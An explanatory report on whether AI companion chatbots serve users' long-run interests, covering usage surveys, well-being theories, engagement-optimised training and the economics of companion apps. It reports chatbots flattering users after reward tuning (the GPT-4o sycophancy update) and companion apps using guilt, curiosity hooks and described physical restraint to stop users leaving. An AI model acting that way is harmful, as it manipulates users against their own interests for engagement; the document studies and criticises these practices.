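# AI substitutes for human contact and activity, and whether they serve people's long-run interests

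## What simulated substitutes are and what "long-run interests" means

An AI substitute for human contact is a machine-made experience that replaces time with another person. Suppose a nurse comes home after a bad shift. She thinks of ringing a friend but tells ChatGPT what happened instead, and gets some sympathy and a sensible idea about how to talk to her manager. She feels better and goes to bed. AI can also replace activities, as when somebody watches an AI-generated video of a mountain path instead of going outside, though researchers have studied this much less than chatbots.

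People disagree about whether products that make this easy are good for those who use them. Some critics object that companies build them to bring in revenue, which may have little to do with what helps the nurse. Others think contact with a real person has a value no simulation can supply. Some defenders reply that adults choose these products and can judge them. Others argue, more modestly, that a substitute is acceptable for someone who can't get the real thing. Part of the disagreement is about facts, on which experiments and surveys provide evidence, and the rest is about what it means for something to be good for a person.

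### Companions, substitutes and supplements

An AI companion is a chatbot (a program that converses in ordinary language) that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Companies such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi build products for this purpose. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) identifies human-like avatars, personalities that users can customise, and long-term memory as typical features of these apps.

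The nurse used a general-purpose assistant for companionship for twenty minutes, rather than a companion app. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), the report of a Stanford workshop that the AI company Anthropic co-organised, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category", and argues that the same relationships and risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot.

Whether her conversation was a substitute depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she rings the friend as well, the chatbot is a supplement. If she uses it to work out how to tell the friend that she is thinking of quitting, it is practice for that conversation. If nobody was awake to ring, it replaced an evening of brooding alone. The text on her screen could be nearly identical in every case, so researchers can't tell from a company's chat logs which one occurred, and they can learn it from a survey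 only if they ask.

They seldom do, though Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) comes close. It found that about a third of the American teenagers who had used AI companions had at some point chosen to discuss something important with one instead of with a person. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 40% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had used it to practise conversations or social skills. A central theme of the Stanford workshop was that companions should prepare people for human connection and not replace it. Rehearsal counts as such preparation only if the conversation with a person eventually happens, and the 40% includes children for whom it never did.

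### How many people use AI this way

Estimates vary a good deal, mostly because researchers ask different questions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous twelve months, 33% said they had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most (68%) had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used products designed for companionship. The participants had also agreed to take part in a month-long experiment on talking to chatbots, so they may have been more willing than the average Briton to confide in one.

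The American figures for adults are lower. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. About half used chatbots; 10% of all adults used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The British question also counted social interaction, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

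In the best-known survey of teenagers' use of AI companions, conducted by Common Sense Media in April and May 2025, 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used one at least once. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) explains that this included ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way. Michael Robb, Common Sense Media's head of research, told Klein (2025), in *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Many were just curious or wanted entertainment. Common Sense Media put the share who had used companions for social interaction and relationships at about one in three.

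In autumn 2025, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers for *How Teens Use and View AI*, and found that 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In March 2026 Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whether they used AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems", and 37% of those who used AI did, 5% of them daily. That is roughly 32% of all children in the age group. So somewhere between an eighth and a third of young Americans have done something like what the nurse did, and far fewer do it routinely. Given the choice, 56% would take a personal problem to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot.

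Only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT are about relationships and personal reflection, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a blog post by a co-author of the study that produced the figure. The blog post disputes a *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people rarely post about routine uses such as asking for a recipe. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts 11% of usage in a broader category, "expressing", which covers reflection, exploration and play.

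The 1.9% and the 33% are compatible because the 1.9% is a share of messages and the 33% is a share of people. Someone who sends ChatGPT a hundred messages a week, two of them about her marriage, belongs to the 33%, even though 98% of her messages are about something else. The 1.9% also leaves out Replika, Character.AI and every other product people use mainly for company.

Companies tend to track engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product, measured by session length, messages sent and return visits. A related measure is retention, the share of users still using the product a given number of days after they started. Both are easy to record, but neither measures whether users benefit. If the nurse writes to the chatbot every night for a year, her engagement is high whether the chats are helping her or she has no one left to ring. Academics sometimes define engagement more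 broadly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, include in "social engagement" how much users disclose about themselves and how far they treat the chatbot as a companion.

### Three accounts of what is good for a person

A person's long-run interests are whatever makes her life go well over months and years, as opposed to what feels good in a session. This definition leaves open what makes a life go well. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study mostly by researchers at Google, sets out the three main theories and the standard objections to each.

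Hedonists equate well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a friendship is good for the nurse only insofar as it makes her life more pleasant, so if the chatbot soothed her as well as the friend would have, she lost nothing that evening. But later evenings count too, and if her friends stop calling because she never calls them, and she is lonely by spring, her loneliness could easily outweigh the relief. Critics object that pleasure is not the only thing worth having for its own sake (Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine" is the famous version of this argument) and that hedonism values vicious pleasures as much as fine ones. They also object that nobody can compare one person's pleasure with another's. Gabriel and colleagues think this last objection is more a problem for economists and policymakers who want to apply hedonism than a reason to think it false.

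Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. The nurse wanted to talk to the chatbot, and she did. Many desire theorists, though, give weight only to certain desires, such as those about the overall shape of one's life or those one would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. If the nurse, on reflection, wants to be someone with two or three close friends, a habit of chatbot evenings gives her what she wants in the moment but erodes something she wants more. If she finds phone calls draining and would still choose the chatbot when fully informed, a desire theorist has no objection. The theory does not easily account for benefits that nobody foresaw. The friend might have had troubles of her own that night, and the nurse might have been glad of a conversation she would never have chosen.

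According to objective list theories, certain things are good for people however they feel about them. Typical entries are pleasure, knowledge and deep relationships. On this view, the phone call would have been good for the nurse in a way the chat was not, even if she would have felt no better for it and didn't want to make it. The advantage may be small, since one missed call rarely harms a friendship and the relief she got is also on the list. The obvious objection is about who decides what goes on the list, and what entitles them to overrule a woman who insists that she is content.

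In practice these theories disagree less often than one might expect. If a year of confiding in chatbots left people lonelier, further from the lives they wanted and with fewer friends, a supporter of any of the three would call that a harm. The theories disagree about someone who feels fine, has what she wants even on reflection, and has almost no human contact. How much that disagreement matters here depends on how many such people there are, which is a factual question.

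### How to read the studies

Nobody can observe well-being directly, so researchers use proxies. They ask people how they feel or how satisfied they are with life, or they record observable behaviour, such as hours spent with others. The choice of proxy implicitly favours one theory of well-being over another. For example, a questionnaire about mood will not detect a loss that matters only under an objective list theory.

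Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire such as the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In its 20-question version, people rate how often they have feelings such as lacking companionship, each on a four-point scale from "never" to "always", for a total score between 20 and 80. Shorter versions exist, and some surveys use a single question, which is less precise.

In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. Using AI might make children lonely, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else, such as a change of school, might cause both. Common Sense Media is clear that one survey can't separate these explanations. Researchers can test whether a chatbot causes loneliness by assigning chatbots to people at random, as Kirk and colleagues did. Lonely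 and sociable people then end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the chatbot.

Experiments are short, and participants use the chatbot because someone asked them to. Studies that follow ordinary users for longer avoid these problems but lack random assignment. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and went back to them about a year later, when 439 answered; the other 63% may have differed from those who stayed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a Virginia state report, describes growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional and relational harms, but little evidence that design features cause these harms across the population.

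The choice of comparison also matters. A trial that compares using a chatbot with doing nothing may show that the nurse was better off typing than brooding, but it can't show that she was as well off as she would have been talking to someone on the phone.

Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD). One SD is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average. If the SD on the 20-question loneliness scale is 10 points, a small effect of 0.1 SD is one point, the same as changing one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely". A large effect of 0.8 SD is eight such changes. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.1 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to ahead of 54% of it, and a gain of 0.8 SD moves them ahead of 79%. "Statistically significant" means only that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that big. With a few thousand participants,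 even a difference too small for anyone to notice can be statistically significant.

Correlational studies often report standardised coefficients, which are also measured in standard deviations (SDs). Zhang and colleagues found a coefficient of −0.17 between how intensively people used chatbots and how much time they spent with others in person. A user one SD above the average in intensity therefore spent about 0.17 SD less time with people, holding the other variables in the model constant. Both measurements come from the follow-up survey, so the coefficient doesn't show which came first.

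All of these are averages. An average worsening of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone gets slightly lonelier, or that nine people in ten don't change and the tenth gets worse by a full standard deviation. It takes a much larger study to distinguish between these possibilities than to find the average.

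## The objection that companies build for revenue, not for users' welfare

Companies that sell AI companions earn more when people use them more, so they tune the products to increase use. But changes that increase use don't always help users. The objection is that if a company keeps tuning for long enough, its product will drift away from its users' interests, even if nobody there wishes them harm.

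The claim about revenue is the easiest to check. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that six popular companion apps made money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Advertising income grows with the time people spend in the app, while subscription income depends less directly on use. Because each reply uses computing power that the company pays for, a heavy user is less profitable in a given month than a subscriber who never opens the app. But people who stop using an app tend to cancel, so a company that relies on subscriptions still has good reason to care about retention.

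Whether companies really tune their products for use is also fairly easy to check, because several have published how they do it.

### How Chai Research trained for engagement

Engagement optimisation means training or designing a product to increase engagement or retention. An early and unusually explicit example comes from Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The team started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is very weak by today's standards. They first trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

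They then needed a way to tell engaging replies from dull ones. Paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies is slow and expensive, so they took labels automatically from what users did. In the simplest version, a reply counts as engaging if the user writes again. More generally, the $i$-th reply in a conversation gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the user sends at least } K \text{ more messages} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

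With $K = 1$, any further message is enough. The team found that $K = 2$ worked a little better and that higher values didn't help.

Next they trained a reward model, which is a model that scores a chatbot's possible replies so that the company can select or reinforce the high-scoring ones. Theirs was a small language model that took in the recent conversation and a candidate reply $r_i$, and estimated the probability of a good label:

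$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, \text{ the conversation so far})$$

Finally, they used the reward model to choose what users saw. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted $N$ different replies, the reward model scored them all, and the app displayed only the top scorer:

$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r \,\in\, \{r^1, \dots, r^N\}} R(r)$$

This is known as best-of-$N$ sampling. The whole effect comes from discarding drafts, with no change to the chatbot. The team usually had it draft four replies. Drafting sixteen lengthened conversations by about another 14% but took four times as much computing.

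These formulas don't measure whether the conversation did the user any good. Suppose the nurse from the previous section tells a Chai bot about her bad shift, feels better, says thanks and goes to bed. The bot's last reply gets a 0, the same score it would have got if she had closed the app out of boredom. A reply so irritating that she stayed up arguing with the bot would have got a 1.

This affects which reply the bot chooses. Suppose it drafts four answers to her first message. The numbers below are invented, and the benefit to her is in arbitrary units.

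| Draft reply | Chance she writes again | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| "That sounds exhausting. Get some sleep, and in the morning write down what you want to tell your manager." | 0.35 | +3 |
| "Does your friend know how bad it's got? She'd probably like to hear from you." | 0.45 | +4 |
| "What exactly did your manager say?" | 0.75 | +1 |
| "She sounds jealous of you. I've noticed something else about her, actually." | 0.90 | −2 |

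The app sends the last draft because it is the most likely to get an answer. That draft is also the only one of the four that leaves her worse off. If the app had picked a draft at random, the average benefit would have been +1.5.

We could just as easily invent numbers that give the opposite result. If the question about the manager helps her think through what happened, its benefit might be +5, and if it is well judged, she might have a 95% chance of answering it. The same procedure would then pick the best of the four replies. Selecting for engagement harms people only when the replies that keep them talking tend to be worse for them than the replies they would otherwise have got.

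Chai measured the results with A/B tests, randomly giving users different versions of its product and comparing what they did. Most of these tests ran for about twelve hours and measured the average number of messages a user sent per conversation. Irvine and colleagues report a headline gain of up to 70% in conversation length, though the largest gain in the experiments they describe in detail is about 54%. To measure retention, they split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for thirty days. The best reward model raised the share of users still chatting on day 30 by 30%, relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

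The thirty-day test compared three ways of labeling a reply as good. The first required the user to write again. The second required that the user not press the app's button for regenerating a reply they don't like. The third required both.

| A reply counts as good if the user... | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
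| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Selecting for "writes again" lengthened conversations the most and brought the fewest people back. Pressing the regenerate button is a fairly direct complaint about a reply, so people seem to have returned to the app over the month partly because the replies were better. This is mildly reassuring. A company that wants customers to be around in a month has somewhat different incentives from one that wants them to stay up another twenty minutes, and the first seems to do well by giving people replies they don't object to, although they may not object to a reply that is bad for them.

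### What other signals teach a chatbot

Companies can train chatbots on many other things users do, and each choice seems to distort the chatbot differently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that users could add to replies from Meta's AI assistant. About one reply in a thousand got a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. When they gave hearts a small weight, users gave 9.7% more of them in a live test, and the model's helpfulness score fell by 4%. When they tripled the weight, hearts rose by 28% and helpfulness fell by 16%.

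The more heavily trained version also started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Users often give a heart as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations every reply included it. Follow-up questions fell by about half. Chai's label counted a goodbye as a failure and this one tended to reward it, but neither measured whether the user was ready to leave.

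Meta's more recent work on companion-like characters is closer to Chai's. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and states that the goal was to increase engagement. The paper divides engagement into breadth, roughly how regularly people used the characters during a test week, and depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight versions released between the public launch in July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

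The team tried a signal derived from Chai's label, which was whether the user wrote again within ten minutes, and also tried thumbs-up reactions. They concluded that such signals were too easy to game to train the chatbot on directly. For example, people tend to give a thumbs-up while exchanging pleasantries at the end of a conversation, so a chatbot trained to earn that reaction learns to flatter. Meta instead relied mainly on trained annotators, who compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. It used the behavioural signals only to help select training examples.

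Even so, depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9% with version 12, although one of the reward models had scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high figure. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. The team took this as a sign that they had trained too hard against an imperfect reward model, and they set limits to prevent it happening again. So companies do have a reason to remove gimmicks, at least when the gimmicks put people off. But Meta noticed this problem because engagement fell, and by that measure a gimmick that made people stay longer and feel worse would have looked like a success.

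Other changes over the fifteen versions were probably good for users. The characters broke their creators' instructions 26.6% of the time in an early version and 5.8% in a later one, and they refused fewer harmless requests. Optimising for engagement can also remove many annoyances.

The best-known case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it tended to affirm users' views and choices whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. If the nurse had announced at midnight that she was going to resign by text message, it might well have encouraged her.

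OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked fine alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The standard tests before release went well, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model, but a few expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the good test results. It decided to release the update, which it later described as "the wrong call", and began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in a thread on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

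This episode supports only part of the objection. Nobody pays OpenAI for a thumbs-up, and the company added the signal in the hope of making a better product. The problem arose because people approve in the moment of things that don't serve them well. If revenue alone drove OpenAI's decisions, one would not expect it to withdraw, within days, a version that its test users liked because it judged that version to be bad for them.

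### Why a company that meant well could still get it wrong

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that the problem would remain even if companies cared only about their users' happiness. A company can observe what people do, but it usually can't observe how much good it does them, so it infers the benefit from the behaviour. The paper compares this to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away, though if it had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

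They build a mathematical model of someone scrolling through a feed. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is in front of it, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. They count only the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants, much as some desire theorists count only considered desires.

In the model, each video is worth $\bar{v}$ on average to a user's reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ if she spent it on something else. After each video, she still wants more with probability $q$. Once she has had enough, further videos are worth nothing to her. But with probability $p$ a video triggers her impulsive side, and then she watches the next one whether or not she has had enough. The authors call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content.

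Her session therefore has two phases. In the first, she watches $1/(1-q)$ videos on average and gains $\bar{v} - W$ from each. In the second, she has had enough but can't tear herself away. This lasts for $p/(1-p)$ videos on average, and each costs her $W$. Her expected session length $T$ and expected net benefit $S$ are

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

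If $E[S]$ would be negative, her reflective side sees it coming and she doesn't open the app at all, so both are zero.

Suppose $W = 1$, $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$. She then wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos harder to stop watching without making them any better. In the last row, the company instead makes them hold her real interest for longer.

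| | $p$ | $q$ | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Moderate pull | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| The most she will put up with | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more than that | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Content of more lasting interest | 0 | 0.933 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that adjusts moreishness to maximise viewing time will stop at fifteen videos, where the user gets no net benefit from the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that her net benefit always falls to zero when moreishness is the only thing the company can change. As long as she still gains something overall, the company can make the videos slightly more moreish and she will stay slightly longer, so viewing time peaks only when her gain has run out. If the company then goes a little further, she deletes the app, and the company can't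 see why its most devoted user has quit.

In the last row she also watches fifteen videos, and she gains 7.5. A company that looks only at session length can't tell the best outcome in the table from one in which she gains nothing.

In practice, the qualities that make content moreish (that make people want more of it) often make it more enjoyable too. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore consider a case in which each video's value rises with its moreishness.

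Suppose we start from the first row of the table, and the value rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to $p$. Her net benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Her viewing time keeps rising until she watches nearly nineteen videos and again gains nothing. So a company that increases engagement may help its users at first and later start to harm them, without being able to see the change in its own figures.

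The model is about feeds, and chatbots differ in at least one relevant way. A chatbot user has to write something to keep the conversation going, which gives her more chances to stop and think than a feed that plays the next video automatically. This probably makes $p$ lower. But a chatbot can respond when she is about to leave.

If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, changing how companies earn money would not be enough. A charity that judged its companion app by how long people talked to it would make the same mistakes as a company that sold advertisements. The profit motive still matters, because a charity that discovered these mistakes would presumably want to correct them, while a company might find this expensive.

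### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The argument also needs evidence that what keeps people talking to chatbots is sometimes bad for them, or at least unwelcome. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) provides tentative evidence from the logs of people who had often talked to chatbots at great length. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it otherwise was. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed in a conversation may both invite such messages and keep talking.

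De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on what happens when a user tries to leave a chatbot. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest ones. So an app often gets a clear signal that a user is about to leave.

They then tested how six apps respond to that signal. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers read every reply to the goodbye and judged 37% of those from the five ordinary commercial apps to be emotionally manipulative.

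| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The researchers included Flourish, a wellness app, as a contrast. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it had no advertisements and sold no premium extras. With its 200 farewells included, the overall share is 31%.

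The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative answers, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer, demanding an answer to a question, and hinting at something the user would miss by leaving. In 13%, the companion described physically holding the user back.

To find out whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six answers at random. The control group got a friendly farewell, and the others got one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps, such as "You're leaving already?" or "I exist solely for you, remember?" Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

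All five lines kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It leaves out what the "one more thing" is, so anyone who wants to find out has to reply. People who got this line sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 in the control group. This is the source of the study's best-known figure, an increase of up to 14 times, which is so large partly because people who get a normal goodbye hardly ever write again. In absolute terms, the line gained Jessie three or four messages and about eighty seconds. The other four lines gained between 0.7 and 1.4 extra messages.

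Participants also rated how they had felt on reading Jessie's answer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after all five lines, but it didn't make them stay longer, which fits with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of these effects. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, they found that three quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite, including one who assured the chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

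In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who got the hook were more curious than the control group but expected no more enjoyment from continuing. These messages therefore seem to belong to the second phase, as the reflective side in the Kleinberg model would count them.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges, imagined that it came from an app they were using, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit.

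| The companion's answer | Average intention to quit |
|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 74 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 48 |
| "One more thing" | 43 |

The first three manipulative answers clearly made people more inclined to quit, but the last two made no statistically significant difference. The line that kept people longest was one of those two, so a company that tested all five would have good reason to keep it. Whether customers can discipline companies in such cases depends on how well the market for these products works, and customers would first have to notice the manipulation.

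These experiments show that a manipulative goodbye can keep people on an app for a minute or so without their enjoying it, but they don't show that companies designed the apps to do this. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training for engagement, developers' instructions, or something else. On several of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of them created by users, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend will object when someone leaves. A language model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might also produce such objections without being instructed to.

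### Whether the incentive leads to harm

The objection is weakest where it infers what happens to users from what companies have reason to do. A restaurant also earns more when people come back, and most restaurants do this by cooking food that people like. Showing that a product harms people requires evidence of how they fare. Chai measured how long users talked and whether they returned, and Meta measured much the same. De Freitas and colleagues measured the ten minutes after a goodbye. A user who spends an extra eighty seconds with Jessie has lost very little, unless it happens every night or the same methods shape the rest of the conversation too.

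The farewell results show that incentives alone don't determine how a product behaves. All five commercial apps profit from use, yet the most manipulative was over four times as likely as the least manipulative to try to stop someone leaving. The least manipulative was Chai, whose maker had openly selected replies for their chance of getting an answer. That was two years earlier, and its system may have changed completely since, but anyone predicting manipulation from how openly the makers pursued engagement would probably have ranked Chai as the most manipulative. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. But it differs from the others in purpose, legal form and sources of income, so we can't tell which of these explains its behavior.

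The mental-health company Slingshot AI is a harder case because its product is meant to make people better, yet the company still optimises for retention. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe how they repeatedly rewrote the instructions for its chatbot, Ash. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes, clinical experts reviewed them, and the company tested the surviving versions on real users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the version that brought the most people back the next day, provided that it did no worse on checks for safety and sycophancy. After correcting for the tendency of winning versions to benefit from luck, they estimate that next-day retention rose by 13% in total.

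They would rather have optimised for symptoms of depression, which clinicians measure with the PHQ-9 questionnaire. But symptoms change slowly, and many users never fill in the questionnaire, whereas the app automatically records who comes back. They also cite a study of Ash in which people who used it more improved more, and point out that a chatbot can't help someone who has stopped using it.

These points are a reasonable objection to the idea that engagement and welfare must conflict, but they don't show that the two will stay aligned once a company starts selecting for one of them. People may keep using Ash because they are getting better, in which case persuading others to return would do nothing for their symptoms. A version of Ash that helped someone through a bad evening might bring her back the next day, but so might a version that ended the evening by promising to tell her "one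 more thing" tomorrow. Slingshot's checks and clinicians might well catch the second version, but no one could distinguish it from the first by the retention figure alone. Zhu and colleagues say that effects on lasting mental health need a separate evaluation because they emerge too slowly to test with each change.

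## The defence that users choose these products and can judge them

Defenders of AI companions reply that users are the best judges of whether a companion is good for them. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made this argument in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to ensure that people's relationships with AI are healthy. Zuckerberg said he designs products on the principle that "people are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." He said that when he thinks a habit is bad but the person who has it finds it valuable, in his experience that person is usually right and he hasn't yet understood what they get out of it.

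Zuckerberg has an obvious interest in believing this, since Meta was training its characters for engagement at the time. Patel, who sells no companion, holds a more hesitant version. He called himself "pretty libertarian about this", because people who do something probably think it's good for them, but he doubted that TikTok's users would say they were happy with the time they spend there. John Stuart Mill made the general argument in *On Liberty* (1859), where he held that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

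### What defenders think users get

The nurse who told ChatGPT about her bad shift knows which of her friends were awake, what they are like at midnight, how she slept afterwards and whether she rang one of them that weekend. A critic who has read the whole chat knows none of this. So when the two disagree about whether the chat was good for her, it seems sensible to start by believing the nurse.

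Defenders also point out that many people want more company than they have. Zuckerberg told Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15, but gave no source for either number. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* looked for a source and found that the "three friends" figure resembles a result from a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The real average is probably higher. Bates Ramirez (2025), in *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, cites a 2021 report in which nearly half of Americans said they had three friends or fewer, so more than half had at least four. She also cites a study in which the time Americans spent with friends fell from an hour a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020, though the pandemic must explain some of the drop.

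These corrections don't refute the argument, which requires only that many people are short of company. But while a shortage explains why people want an AI companion, it doesn't show that the companion gives them what they lack. Someone short of sleep wants coffee, which may get her through the day but doesn't replace sleep. Zuckerberg conceded that in-person connections are better in many ways "when you can have them", and guessed that AI would probably not replace them.

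In Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, a podcast recorded when she was Replika's chief executive, founder Eugenia Kuyda explains why she created the product. After a car killed her best friend, Roman, she used his old text messages to build a chatbot that wrote like him, and talking to it helped her grieve. Strangers began talking to it too, and she was surprised by how much they confided in an imitation of a man they had never met. She built Replika to give other people what Roman had given her, a friend who accepted them as they were. She would have counted it a success if it had helped one person, and over 30 million people have since signed up.

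Kuyda expects the stigma to fade, as it did for online dating, which people once hid and now take for granted. Many defenders find the stigma paternalistic because it overrides people's choices for their own good. If the nurse felt calmer and slept, her calm was real whatever produced it. Anyone who calls it false comfort is either mistaken about how she felt or telling her she shouldn't value that feeling. A critic can reply that comfort misleads when it rests on a false belief, such as the belief that the chatbot was worried about her. The nurse had no such belief, but some users do.

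Kuyda takes a much weaker position than Zuckerberg, because she doesn't think that whatever users choose is good for them. Asked about people who marry their chatbots, she said it was fine "as long as it's making you happier in the long run" (Tangermann, *Replika CEO*). She also thinks a companion built to hold people's attention would turn out badly, and compares it to a "toxic, codependent" relationship. People stay in such relationships for years, so she seems to accept that users could keep choosing a companion that harms them.

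### Why a harmful product should lose customers

If people can judge what is good for them, they should stop using a companion that leaves them worse off. Its maker then has a reason to fix it, even if the maker cares only about money. Kuyda thinks this incentive works best when people pay for the product directly. She told Masters of Scale that it was very important "for the user to pay and not be the product".

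Some simple arithmetic shows why payment matters. Suppose a subscriber pays $p$ a month and talks to the companion for $h$ hours a month, each hour costs the company $k$ in computing, and a share $c$ of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for $1/c$ months, and the company's total profit from her is

$$V = \frac{p - kh}{c}$$

Extra hours only add to the company's costs. For a free user who sees advertisements worth $a$ an hour, the profit is $(a-k)h/c$ instead, so extra hours increase profit as long as $a$ is larger than $k$. The table uses invented numbers: a price of $10 a month, computing at 10 cents an hour and advertisements at 15 cents an hour.

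| How the companion responds when users leave | Hours a month | Share who quit each month | Profit per subscriber | Profit per free user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets them go | 20 | 10% | $80 | $10 |
| Uses a trick that annoys them | 30 | 12.5% | $56 | $12 |
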